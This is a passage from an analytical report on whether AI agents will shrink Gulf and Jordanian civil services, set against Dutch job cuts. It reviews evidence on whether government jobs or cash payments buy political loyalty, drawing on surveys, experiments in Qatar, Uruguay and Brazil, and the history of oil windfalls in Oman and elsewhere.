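One planned reform could reduce the need for staff even without AI. Inspectors posing as members of the public found that people often had to come back because the one employee who handled their request was away. The government wants staff at a single counter to handle any request, which should save citizens repeat visits and would also let one employee cover for several specialists. It also plans to map its service centres by 2027, which would help it decide which of its roughly 1,000 offices and branches to merge if it chose to do so.

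Ministers have talked about retraining. In August 2026 Badria al-Balbisi, the minister for public sector development, said that AI would require new skills from employees and their managers, Khaberni reported. She also described a system that should handle 50 to 70% of complaints and requests automatically. She did not link that figure to any number of posts.

The November headcount of 220,000 came with a figure for employees who could use flexible hours, remote work or job rotation. Fayez al-Nahar, the head of the civil service commission, put it at about 60,000, according to Khaberni. The rules for these arrangements exempt education and health. The figure is probably a better guide to the number of office jobs than the 2016 survey used in the previous section, although not all 60,000 employees are clerks. Applying that section's 24 to 82% range for automatable clerical work to the 60,000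 gives about 14,000 to 49,000 posts, which is narrower than the earlier range of 11,000 to 88,000.

Only about 4,000 people use these arrangements so far. The commission is also studying a four-day week, including how it would affect services now that more of them are online, but the government has not decided on it. If employees worked shorter hours for the same pay, the government would be giving them the time that software saves while keeping every post, much as view two predicts. They could also work four longer days, which would not reduce anyone's work.

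### What earlier digital services did to headcounts

Earlier rounds of digitisation did not visibly shrink the government payroll in Kuwait or Jordan. By the statistical bureau's count, the number of Kuwaitis in government jobs rose by 46% between the end of 2014 and early 2024, about twice as fast as the citizen population, which grew by a little over a fifth. Kuwait launched Sahel, its government services app, late in that period, in 2021. In Jordan, the household survey's growth rate of 1.4% a year implies that the number of Jordanians in public jobs rose by about 13% between 2016 and 2025.

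The UAE has a longer history of online government, which Dubai Media Office puts at 20 years, from the first electronic services to mobile apps and UAE Pass, a digital identity system. Without staff numbers for the same departments over that time, we cannot tell whether those systems replaced clerks, helped them handle a fast-growing population or gave them less to do.

The payroll growth shows that governments can spend years moving services online while adding employees, which makes a stable or growing headcount after AI more plausible. Digital services may still have saved labour. Kuwait might have hired even more people without them, and both states also needed teachers, nurses and police.

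This precedent is a limited guide because, under most older systems, a clerk still read, checked and approved on a screen the forms that citizens submitted from home. An AI agent can do the checking too, as the UAE's permit system does, which leaves far less of the clerk's job. In April the UAE cabinet also approved rules for ministries to collect data once and share it, which could remove work that remained under the earlier systems because their databases were not connected.

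### The Dutch government starts with the cuts

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced a target for reducing its staff. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) quotes State Secretary Eric van der Burg as saying the state must be "simpler, smarter, and smaller". EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026) reports that the government estimates it will need about 25,000 fewer full-time employees than the 160,016 it had at the end of 2025. That is a cut of almost 16%. Police and defence are exempt.

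The savings are less closely tied to AI than many headlines suggest, because they also depend on simpler administration, including a drive to remove 500 rules a year. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI plan will follow in 2027. The Dutch government has thus estimated how many posts it can lose before publishing how much of their work AI will do, whereas the UAE did the reverse.

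The expected saving of about €3.5 billion a year from 2035 is roughly €140,000 per post. That seems high for an average civil servant, even with pension contributions and office costs, so some of the saving may come from elsewhere, such as external contractors. The cut also looks less drastic when compared with recent growth. *Dutch cabinet wants AI to help slash civil service* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the number of civil servants rose from 140,000 in 2021 to 170,000 in 2025. This is presumably a count of people, which would explain why it exceeds the number of full-time posts. *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that central government staff grew by 41% between 2018 and 2025. If that figure also refers to full-time posts, the government would still be almost a fifth larger after the cut than it was in 2018.

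The plan requires staff numbers to fall by about 1.9% a year for nine years. If 4% of staff left each year, ministries could achieve this by filling slightly more than half of their vacancies, which is close to the example under view three. But a graduate in the Netherlands who does not get one of those jobs has many other possible employers.

The main political difference between the Netherlands and Kuwait is how much citizens depend on government posts. Central government posts make up less than 2% of Dutch employment, and the planned cut would affect roughly one worker in 400. If Kuwait cut the same share of the government posts held by its citizens, it would eliminate about 62,000, or one for every eight Kuwaitis in the workforce. A Dutch employee who loses a post keeps the same health care, state pension and unemployment benefits as other residents, and could probably earn a similar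 salary elsewhere. A Kuwaiti would lose the main regular payment that the state makes to working citizens.

The savings also go to different people. Dutch taxpayers pay for the civil service, so a party can win votes by promising to make it smaller. Kuwaitis pay almost no tax, so they would gain little directly from a smaller wage bill unless the government shared the savings with them. Jordan is between the two, because most families pay sales tax but two in five employed Jordanians have a public job.

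Even so, a state without the Gulf's bargain may refuse to replace its staff with AI. The Straits Times reports that France's government is giving all public employees an AI assistant and has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. Unions, legal protection and worries about the quality of services can preserve posts, so Gulf ministers' silence about cuts is by itself weak evidence of patronage.

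The Dutch cuts may not happen either. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, pointed out that more hiring followed previous cuts, according to The Straits Times. She also expects AI to create work for officials, because people can use it to file complaints. Chris Schmitz and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", in which AI helps people send governments far more complaints, claims and requests. Jordan's complaints system could face the same problem. If it handled 60% of complaints automatically but the number of complaints doubled, its staff would still have 80% of their old workload.

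The Netherlands will still be a useful comparison for the Gulf. If Dutch agencies shrink while Gulf ministries using similar software keep hiring new clerks to replace those who leave, politics becomes a more likely explanation for the difference. If both keep their staff, the software may save less work than expected, or new demands may take up the time it saves.

### Figures that would show a real change

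New hires are a better early sign than total headcount, which responds slowly to a cut in hiring. The replacement rate shows such a cut most directly. If 1,000 office employees leave a ministry in a year and it hires 900 people to do office work, the rate is 90%. A fall to 40% soon after the ministry introduces AI agents would favour views one and three, especially if the ministry still replaced nearly all the teachers who left.

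| Figure for office staff | If the job is mainly a payment | If AI is reducing state employment |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens hired each year | About as many as before | Fewer, perhaps from the first year |
| Leavers whom the ministry replaces | Nearly all | A falling share |
| Cases that each employee handles without AI | Falling | Steady, as fewer people share the remaining work |
| Foreign employees and contractors | Likely to lose work first | Likely to lose work first, followed by citizens' posts |

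Hiring could also fall because oil prices are low or the budget is tight, so researchers need to compare departments that adopted agents early with similar ones that adopted them late. The UAE's staged introduction could allow this comparison, since each ministry will have its own targets. Kuwait's nominations are less useful because they do not show how many nominees take up a post or how many employees they replace.

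Contractors can make a cut look larger than it is. If a ministry leaves 100 posts empty and pays a software company for 60 people to check the software's output, its payroll falls by 100 people, but the work done by humans falls by only about 40 people's worth. Citizens who wanted those posts still have 100 fewer jobs open to them, unless the company hires some of them. Measuring the real cut would require governments to publish what they spend on contractors, and preferably how many people those contractors employ.

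Citizens and foreigners also need to be counted separately. If a Gulf ministry dismisses 50 foreign clerks and hires 30 citizens, its total headcount falls by 20, even though the public-employment bargain now covers 30 more people.

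## Whether a government job wins support, and whether cash would do the same

A staff count can show that a ministry kept its clerks, but not whether their jobs made them more loyal to the ruler. All four views assume an answer to the question of loyalty. If jobs win no support, rulers have been wasting much of the money they spend on them, and the outsiders in view three are no more dangerous than the insiders. View four also assumes that cash wins about as much support as a job.

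Surveys of political opinion in the Gulf are scarce. Giacomo Luciani, who drew the distinction between production and allocation states, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* that the Arab Barometer, a large academic survey of the region, polled Saudi Arabia only in 2011 and had never polled the UAE. Existing surveys mostly measure approval of the government, but a ruler can manage with acquiescence, such as that of a clerk who dislikes the government but stays home during a protest.

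### Ministry staff and other public employees

The most direct evidence on jobs comes from Nimah Mazaheri, a political scientist at Tufts University, whose team surveyed about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis in April and May 2018. Respondents rated their government on job creation, help for the poor, health services and other matters. Khan's *Seminar Summary — Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* reports that ministry employees gave higher ratings than citizens without government jobs, while other public employees were more negative.

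The summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and surveys this small can miss a modest effect. If a survey compared 150 ministry employees with 150 other people and about half of each group approved of the government, a gap of less than 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The team also filled quotas for age, sex and province instead of choosing people at random, and more than two-thirds of the Saudi respondents had a college education.

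It also matters whom the ministry staff are compared with. Khan notes that about 90% of employed Emiratis work for the government, so if 400 of the Emiratis in the survey had jobs, only about 40 would have worked in private firms. The people without government jobs would then be mostly students, retirees, the unemployed and people looking after a home, who differ from ministry staff in much more than their employer.

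Ministry staff in the two countries tend to be older, better educated, wealthier and male, so their higher ratings might reflect those traits rather than their jobs. Mazaheri's other research makes age and education unlikely explanations. Tufts Now's *A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns* (2023) reports that older and better-educated Saudis judged their government more harshly, while less educated young men were more likely to approve of it. Wealth and family connections are harder to rule out, since a family close to the rulers may both like them more and have better access to ministry posts.

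Mazaheri suggests that employees outside the ministries, such as those in the courts, see more waste, mismanagement and corruption. If so, some government jobs may reduce goodwill toward the ruler by showing employees how badly the state works. The ministry posts that seem to be linked to approval are also more prestigious and secure, and offer better chances of promotion. Many of these posts are probably office jobs, so AI agents could replace some of the jobs that win the most support.

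Jordan also employs many citizens, but Mazaheri found widespread discouragement and negative attitudes towards the government there. He notes that its public jobs pay poorly and lack the perks of those in the Gulf. Jordan also has high unemployment and little oil, so comparing it with the Gulf cannot show how much of the discontent is due to low pay. Jordanians came to view democracy more positively between 2006 and 2019, but their discontent did not change the political system. They may therefore be acquiescing to the king's rule without much approving of his government.

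Some evidence suggests that approval rises after a government spends more. *Back to the 70s*, an essay Hertog seems to have written in 2012 or 2013, reports that young Saudis' approval of their government rose significantly between 2011 and 2012, after the king's large package of jobs and pay rises. But Syria descended into civil war over the same year, which may have led young Saudis to value their own government more, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

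### Can Gulf citizens answer honestly?

Luciani doubts that people in these surveys felt safe saying what they thought, given the surveillance and harsh punishment of dissent. A university researcher in the UAE agreed to discuss employment policy with DW only anonymously, because criticising the government there can be dangerous.

Fear probably raises approval ratings overall, but that alone would not explain why ministry staff gave higher ratings than other public employees. Fear could explain the gap if ministry staff were more afraid, perhaps because they had better jobs to lose. The other employees' lower ratings at least show that some public employees were willing to criticise the state to an interviewer.

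People may also repeat what their governments have taught them to say. *The rentier mentality, 30 years on* (Hertog 2020) found that an unusually large share of Gulf citizens said they favoured hard work, competition and a small state, while many still relied on the state in their own career choices. In the same surveys, people expressed high loyalty to their governments and confidence in them. Those answers may be as poor a guide to behaviour as the answers about competition seem to be.

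### What Qataris would give up last

Gengler and colleagues avoided some of these problems in Qatar by asking people to choose between benefits rather than judge the government. They surveyed 812 citizens by telephone in early 2016. When they asked people to rate eight benefits from 0 to 10, all but freedom from tax averaged between 8.4 and 9.7, so the ratings hardly distinguished between them.

The researchers then asked each person to imagine that the state had to cut spending, and to choose which of two packages to keep. Each package combined two randomly chosen benefits, such as free electricity and government jobs, or free healthcare and no taxes. Pairing the benefits let people protect one they might be embarrassed to ask for, since nobody could tell which of the two they wanted. Each person chose three times. The table shows how much including each benefit changed the chance that people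 would choose a package.

| Benefit | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Free education | +13 | Every citizen |
| Free healthcare | +9 | Every citizen |
| Free water and electricity | +8 | Every citizen |
| Government jobs | +4 | Most citizens, but the best posts need skills or connections |
| Land | 0 | Citizens whose applications succeed |
| Social allowance | −6 | Citizens who meet certain criteria |
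| No taxes | −9 | Every citizen |
| Marriage allowance | −18 | Citizens who meet certain criteria |

Government jobs came out about 10 points ahead of the social allowance and more than 20 ahead of the marriage allowance. This would count against view four if the allowances resembled a citizen income, but people have to apply for them and meet conditions. Gengler and colleagues argue that Qataris most value benefits they can be sure of receiving. If they are right, an equal payment to every citizen might be as popular as free electricity, and more popular than a job. Qataris may instead simply prefer jobs to money. The experiment did not include a cash payment for everyone, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The result for jobs is also statistically weak (p = 0.07), so their true effect might be close to zero.

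In early 2017 the researchers asked another 788 Qataris how they would close a budget deficit if each option cost citizens the same in total. About 30% chose a new tax on goods and services, 23% chose lower allowances, 12% chose charges for water and electricity, and 7% chose lower public salaries. The remaining 27% rejected every option, although the interviewers had not offered that answer. Because more Qataris chose to cut allowances than salaries, a finance minister looking for savings would presumably cut allowances first, which gives citizens some reason to trust cash less than a salary.

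The tax result fits poorly with rentier theory, which treats freedom from tax as central to the bargain. Support for the tax rose with income, from 23% in the poorest quarter of households to 37% in the richest. Gengler and colleagues think richer Qataris may expect to get more back from the state through their connections. Alternatively, poorer households may be less supportive because a tax on goods takes a larger share of their income. Middle-aged people with below-average incomes were especially likely to reject every option, and they would probably resist a plan that swapped their salaries for a smaller payment.

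None of these questions asked whether people supported the emir. A Qatari could value free electricity highly and think no better of the ruler for providing it. Support can also depend on things other than material benefits. Gengler and colleagues recount that an earlier national survey in Bahrain found that political views depended mainly on sectarian solidarity with the government or opposition to it, and much less on personal finances. The Carnegie Endowment surveys mentioned under view three also found that citizens who worried more about security would accept weaker economic performance in return for stability.

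### Wanting a government job

Polls show that many Gulf citizens want government jobs. *Lure of Government Jobs for Saudis*, by Fakhreddine and Owen, uses Gallup interviews with 2,535 Saudis between 2013 and 2015. Among the unemployed, 81% would have preferred a government job and 17% a private one. CIPD's *Private sector ‘needs to appeal to young people’s sense of purpose’* reports Gallup figures from 2017, in which 60% to 63% of residents in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain preferred to work for the government, compared with 37% of people worldwide. The Gulf figures may include migrants as well as citizens.

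The main reason Saudis gave was security. In the earlier Gallup survey, 71% associated stable jobs mostly with the public sector, and 25% with private firms. More associated attractive salaries with the private sector (55%) than with the government (36%), even though, according to Khan, Saudi men in public jobs earned about twice what they would have in private ones. Most (79%) also thought private firms preferred to hire foreigners.

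People can want a government job without supporting the government. A Saudi graduate who thinks the king is wasting the country's money could still sensibly take a secure post with good pay. But the polls do suggest that, if security is most of a government job's appeal, a modest cash payment that people trusted to last might compete with it better than a large one they expected a later budget to cut.

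### Evidence from elected governments

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect where politicians compete in elections, because they can compare narrow winners with narrow losers, who should otherwise be alike, as should their supporters. Two studies of Brazil do this. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, used employment records from 1997 to 2014 and found that political connections strongly affected who got public jobs and led to the hiring of less competent people. Barbosa and Ferreira (2019) found that winning coalitions increased their share of local public workers and wages by 3 to 4 percentage points during a mayor's term.

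Both results show that supporters get jobs, not that a job turns an opponent into a supporter. Public employees would therefore look loyal in a survey even if their jobs had changed nobody's mind. This bias is probably weaker in Kuwait, where the state employs most working citizens, than in Jordan, where it recruits heavily from East Bank families.

In Argentina, politicians who hand out patronage jobs expect more than a vote in return. Employees may campaign, attend rallies and do favours for voters. A Gulf ruler has little use for campaign workers, so government jobs there are unlikely to produce this form of loyalty. Election pressure may also explain some of the hiring. *Essays on Oversized Public Employment and Rentier States* finds that larger resource rents go with more public employment in democracies that have low productivity and high inequality.

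The best evidence on cash comes from Uruguay, which ran an anti-poverty programme called PANES from 2005 to 2007. The government gave each applicant household a score based on its circumstances and paid those on one side of a cut-off. Households just on either side were nearly identical except that one group received the money. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, compared them and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one. (The 2009 working paper had put the effect at 21 to 28 points.)

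The effect also lasted after the programme ended, which is surprising if people support a government only while it pays them. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters know little about politicians and treat a new payment as a sign of their competence or of whom they want to help. Households would still remember this after the payments stopped. Another explanation is that many families with children could move on to new family allowances, so the government was still helping them.

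Cash does not always win votes. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalysed a randomised trial of Mexico's anti-poverty payments and found no reliable effect on support for the governing party. The Uruguayan result may also be a poor guide to a monarchy. Kuwaitis have decades of experience of how their ruling family shares out money, so they would learn less from another payment than Uruguayans learned from PANES about a newly elected government. They also have no previous government from a rival party to compare it with, and most are much richer than the families PANES helped. Still, the Uruguayan study shows that people can give a government credit for cash even if it has not given them a job.

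### Jobs and cash compared

A job lets the government favour one person over another, but the people left out can resent it. In 2011, when Saudi Arabia gave every government employee a bonus of two months' salary, employees of private firms complained. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the billionaire Prince Alwaleed bin Talal matched the bonus for his own staff and urged other employers to do the same. A citizen income would avoid that resentment, but it wouldn't make anyone feel favoured.

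The status of a job is harder to replace with money. When Subway advertised jobs for Emiratis, it caused a huge backlash, according to DW, because citizens do not usually do low-paid service work. People blamed the company, but the researcher DW interviewed saw the backlash as indirect criticism of the government's employment policy. A citizen income would at least let people turn down such work.

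Cash seems easier for a ruler to withdraw than jobs, since Qataris were readier to give up allowances than salaries. This makes cash more attractive to the ruler but less secure for citizens. Evidence from Uruguay suggests that support could outlast the payments, but PANES was always temporary, and Gulf citizens would probably be angrier about losing a payment they had accepted instead of a career.

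A government employee also deals with the state every working day, while a citizen income might be just a monthly bank transfer. Managers can watch employees for signs of disloyalty and promote the cooperative ones. But employees also see how the state behaves, and Mazaheri's results suggest that some of them dislike it. Replacing the jobs with cash would end this daily contact, and it would separate the people who can now organise a strike at work.

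### A test of jobs against cash

A Gulf government could answer much of this question with a lottery. Kuwait's Civil Service Commission, for example, could ask graduates to volunteer and divide them at random into three groups. One group would get ordinary government jobs, another would get the same income without a job, and the third would keep looking for work. Independent researchers would ask everyone's opinion of the government before the lottery and annually for several years afterwards, since gratitude for a new salary may fade.

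The first survey is essential because it shows how much of a later gap in approval comes from the jobs raising approval among new employees, and how much from disappointment lowering it among unsuccessful applicants. If half of each group approved of the government at the start, and 60% of the new employees and 40% of the unsuccessful applicants did a year later, each effect would account for 10 points of the 20-point gap. The effect of disappointment matters most to view three.

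A study would need about 390 people in each of two groups to detect a 10-point difference between them, provided they answered honestly. Paying 390 people 1,600 dinars a month without giving them a job would cost about 7.5 million dinars a year, less than 0.1% of what Kuwait pays its employees.

Getting honest answers to sensitive questions would require a much larger study. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would join a protest against the government". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 20% agree with the sensitive one, and nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. But this method is so imprecise that each group would need roughly 6,300 people, more than Kuwait nominated for government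 jobs in its large batch of October 2026.

The same lottery could test view two by giving some employees a full day's work and others very little. If the idle employees were just as loyal as the busy ones, automating the work would not weaken the bargain.

Researchers could get some of the answer from Jordan without a lottery. Its ministries now hire many employees through competitive tests, so they could compare candidates who scored just above the mark for a job with those who scored just below it, much as Manacorda and colleagues compared Uruguayan households. Jordan's National Aid Fund also uses a formula to decide which poor families receive its Takaful cash payments, which creates a similar cut-off. The two results would not be strictly comparable, because a graduate taking a ministry test is usually better off than a family on Takaful. Both studies would need to follow people long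 enough to see whether those who approved of the government stayed at home when others protested.

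## What rulers did when oil windfalls freed them from taxing citizens

Past windfalls offer evidence of how rulers behaved when they needed their citizens less, whereas surveys can only record what people say about a ruler. A windfall is a large rise in state income that citizens did not produce. Within a few years, oil gave several rulers enough money to do without most of their people's taxes and much of their work. This is the closest past test of view one, that rulers look after people only because they need their taxes and work. If that view is right, these rulers should have kept most of the money. Some did, but others built schools and clinics across their countries and hired most graduates.

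### Two oil states with similar incomes

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) asked why some oil rulers are generous to their citizens and others neglect them. Economists who build formal models of oil states mostly predict neglect, because educated citizens add little to an oil ruler's revenue and may organise against him. Rentier theorists predict generosity, because it keeps citizens quiet.

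Oman and Equatorial Guinea, a small state in Central Africa, fit one prediction each. Both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Oman's fall in child deaths, described under view one, was among the fastest in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. President Obiang's small circle controlled the oil money, most people remained in abject poverty, and the state barely existed outside the security services.

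Oil income per person therefore cannot explain the difference. Elbadawi and Makdisi (2020), in *The Sustainability of GCC Development Under the New Global Oil Order*, take up Ali and Elbadawi's argument (described under view two) that rulers with enough rent per person prefer giving citizens jobs to repressing them. They identify 12 countries with more than $2,000 in rent per person and a median of $5,322. By Eibl and Hertog's figures, Equatorial Guinea was well above both amounts, yet its ruler shared very little. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, suggest instead that rulers share rents in proportion to the threat the recipients pose.

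Eibl and Hertog also argue that threats make oil rulers generous, but they focus on one kind, an organised mass movement trying to take over the central government. Oil money lets a ruler facing such a movement pay for both soldiers and clinics, while a ruler without oil has to choose. Other threats should have less effect, because a ruler can buy off a few rivals individually or wait for a riot to end, and better national schools are unlikely to make separatists give up.

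### Oman before and after 1970

Oman discovered oil in the mid-1960s, when most of its people could not read and it had almost no infrastructure. Sultan Said refused to share the new income. He was determined to stay out of debt, and he thought education would encourage revolt. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 his government allocated 75% of its budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

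A left-wing revolt began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. The rebels' main grievance was that Omanis remained poor while the oil money grew and living standards rose in neighbouring states. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country, which, according to Eibl and Hertog, turned a regional revolt into a threat to the central government. A second group began organising young people across the country in 1969. After it attacked the armed forces in mainland Oman in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

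Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971, but rising oil income kept revenue above spending. Qaboos did not have to cut the army to pay for this. In 1975 he devoted 45% of a budget of more than 500 million rials to defence and security, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

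Said behaved roughly as the first view predicts. He had income that his people did not produce, saw no use in educating them, and spent the money on soldiers. Five years of revolt did not change his mind. The threat led to generosity only because his son and his foreign backers responded to it by removing him.

Oman is a single, unusual case, so it cannot settle the question. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British advisers had a strong influence and that rivalry within the ruling family may have affected Qaboos's choices. Qaboos may also simply have been more generous than his father. But Eibl and Hertog add that other Arabian monarchies, including some without a colonial power or a palace coup, also expanded welfare quickly after waves of revolutionary activity.

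### A test across countries

To test the argument more widely, Eibl and Hertog used V-Dem, an international dataset on political systems that rates each country's anti-system movements from 0 to 4. They counted a rating of 3 or more as a serious threat, and distinguished movements that wanted to take over the state from those that wanted to secede. They classed a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per person a year in oil rents.

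They then estimated how each threatened country would have developed without the threat, using countries that had not faced one. Suppose secondary school enrolment in a threatened oil state rises from 20% to 60%, but the estimate without a threat rises only to 45%. The estimated effect of the threat is then 15 percentage points, which was their average result for secondary enrolment in oil-rich states over the 15 years after a threat began. They also examined primary enrolment and how equally people could get basic health care and education.

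| | Movement trying to take over the state | Separatist movement |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich countries | More equal health care and education, higher secondary enrolment, unclear effect on primary enrolment | Mixed results |
| Oil-poor countries | Mixed results | Worse results, except for primary enrolment |

A second method, which used the amount of oil rent instead of dividing countries into two groups, gave similar results for threatened oil states. The main findings also held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, so they do not depend on the Gulf. The result for equal education was the least secure because it was statistically significant in most but not all versions of the test.

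The effect appeared for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for religious or far-right ones, although there were few of those. It disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil rents with foreign aid or rents from other minerals. These payments are much smaller, so the test may have missed an effect, but the result does not support applying the theory to Jordan, where foreign money comes largely as aid.

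The test also examines only half of view one. It shows that threatened oil rulers did more for their people than they otherwise would have, but not that unthreatened oil rulers did less than rulers without oil. It doesn't measure public employment either. Eibl and Hertog mention government jobs as another way to win people over, but they chose schooling and health because those records cover far more countries and years.

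Rulers stayed generous even after threats faded. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government went on providing services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare systems are hard to reverse, partly because cutting benefits gives people a reason to organise. But repression also rose after threats in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike, and oil rulers could afford both welfare and force.

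### The boom of the 1970s

Oil prices roughly quadrupled between late 1973 and early 1974, and during the 1970s Gulf governments took control of much of the oil industry from foreign companies. In the 1950s, Saudi Arabia had created a system for sharing oil money. According to Hertog, it expanded this system drastically in the 1970s and has kept its basic structure since. He considers public employment the most politically important part.

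*Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* (Herb 2017) describes how oil money reshaped the labour market in the three richest Gulf states, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. Governments had enough oil income to routinely hire most citizens who finished secondary school or university, at wages that paid for a rich-world standard of living. Private firms brought in cheaper workers from abroad. The governments rarely gave those workers citizenship, because each new citizen would have reduced existing citizens' share of the oil money. Foreigners eventually made up 88% of the UAE's population.

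Gulf rulers chose to share the money through jobs, but oil wealth did not make this inevitable. Herb points out that Norway and Trinidad also became rich in oil without dividing their workforces this way, and that Norway's public sector employs a smaller share of workers than Denmark's.

Some of the hiring was needed to staff new schools, hospitals and ministries, but the payrolls eventually grew far beyond that. By comparing Saudi Arabia with countries that have no oil, Hertog estimated in 2013 that over-employment accounted for perhaps half of Saudi spending on public wages. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of view one, because Gulf rulers put more citizens on the payroll just when they least needed their taxes, and kept them there after the state had enough staff.

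### Paying for calm in 2011

In 2011 protests spread across the Arab world while oil averaged more than $100 a barrel, so Gulf rulers had both a reason to share money and the means to do it. The table gives the main promises that Al-Atiqi lists.

| Country | Government jobs and pay | Other payments |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | More than 60,000 law-enforcement jobs, a 15% pay rise and a bonus of two months' salary | About $550 a month for the unemployed |
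| Oman | 50,000 new posts and about $260 a month more for government employees | $390 a month for the unemployed and 50% higher civil service pensions |
| Kuwait | Rises of 70–100% for police and soldiers, then 25% across the public sector in 2012 | 1,000 dinars for every citizen and 18 months of free staple foods |
| Qatar | A 60% rise for nationals and 120% for military officers | — |
| UAE | Rises of 35–45% from January 2012 | — |
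| Bahrain | Higher public salaries | Higher pensions and an allowance for low-paid employees |

The other Gulf states gave $20 billion in aid to Oman and Bahrain, which had the most serious protests of the six. The richer rulers evidently thought it worth paying to calm their neighbours' citizens as well as their own.

Saudi Arabia soon far exceeded its promise of 60,000 jobs. Hertog reports that in September 2012 the government announced it had hired 299,000 Saudis that year, about as many as its official payroll had gained in the previous decade. Even if the government had repeated this every year, it would have hired fewer than three-quarters of the 400,000 or more young Saudis who reached working age annually.

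Hertog concluded that the spending seemed to have worked, since Saudi Arabia avoided major unrest outside some Shiite towns. The rise in young Saudis' approval described in the previous section only weakly supports this, because the interviews ended in January 2012, before most of the hiring. The pay rises, bonuses and promises may have pleased young people, but the 299,000 jobs could hardly have caused the rise in approval.

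The packages also drew citizens away from private firms. Al-Atiqi reports that the number of Omanis in private jobs fell by 4% in 2011, while the number of Kuwaitis entering the public sector nearly doubled. In March 2012 Kuwait's finance minister warned that public wages had reached 85% of oil revenue.

Gulf rulers responded with permanent salaries, a stronger reaction than Eibl and Hertog's theory would predict. They expect brief protests to have little lasting effect on a ruler, and most Gulf rulers faced no threat comparable to Oman's guerrillas. Qatar had no unrest. Gulf rulers may have learned to pay early, before a movement could form, or high oil prices may have made the spending easy to afford.

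### Oil money in Brazilian towns

The Gulf had high oil prices and unrest in the same year, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the money there. Brazil comes closer to an experiment. A 1997 law doubled the standard royalty on oil to 10% and linked it to world prices. A formula divided part of the money among municipalities based on the position of their coastlines relative to offshore fields. Mayors could not influence the formula or the drilling. Most of the oil was far out at sea, so it affected most of these towns only through their budgets. Municipal royalties grew from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, after adjusting for inflation.

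Monteiro and Ferraz (2011), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, compared coastal municipalities in Brazil that received different amounts of oil royalties. For every extra 1,000 reais in royalties per resident, a municipality employed about seven more people per 1,000 residents. About 96% of these extra employees had no tenure, because the law barred mayors from spending royalties on permanent staff. Municipalities hired more education and health workers, but Monteiro and Ferraz found no significant improvement in schooling or in the number of clinics and hospitals.

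Local tax revenue in these towns rose slightly with oil royalties. This fits poorly with the taxation effect in rentier theory, in which oil income leads governments to tax people less.

*Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found a similar gap between money and results. Caselli and Michaels compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. Local governments in the oil areas reported spending much more on housing, education, health and transport. But household surveys and administrative records showed that services and incomes had improved much less, if at all. They called the shortfall "missing money" and suspected embezzlement. Their 2009 working paper found more alleged illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very high.

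In the 2000 election, a large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, or about a third, according to Monteiro and Ferraz. They found no clear effect in 2004 or 2008, though the 2004 result is weak because only 24 mayors of oil-rich towns could stand again. They argue that voters at first did not know about the windfall and took the new jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. As voters learned how much money had arrived and saw how little services had improved, they stopped rewarding the mayor.

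Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, disagree about the reason. They studied 939 municipalities over four elections and used local taxes as a share of the local economy to measure how strong each town's institutions were before most of the money came. A similarly large increase in royalties raised re-election rates by about 6.5 points where institutions were weak but made no significant difference where they were strong. Towns with weak institutions also hired slightly more staff, and a survey found more reports of vote-buying there. Bhavnani and colleagues therefore think mayors bought support instead of fooling voters, and they found no sign that the effect faded.

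The disagreement matters for the public-employment bargain because the two explanations differ on how long jobs can win support. If voters reward a ruler for jobs only until they learn where the money came from, government jobs in the Gulf should have stopped winning support long ago, since everyone there knows about the oil. If jobs work as patronage, they can keep winning support for as long as the money lasts. The evidence from Brazil now leans towards patronage, at least where nobody can hold the mayor to account. But Brazilian mayors need votes every four years and can decline to renew temporary contracts, whereas Gulf rulers need no votes and rarely dismiss citizens. Brazil is therefore better evidence that windfalls cause hiring than that the hiring makes people loyal to a monarch.

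### The dispute over oil and democracy

Researchers have long argued about whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. Ross's 2001 article compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after accounting for income and several other differences. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian.

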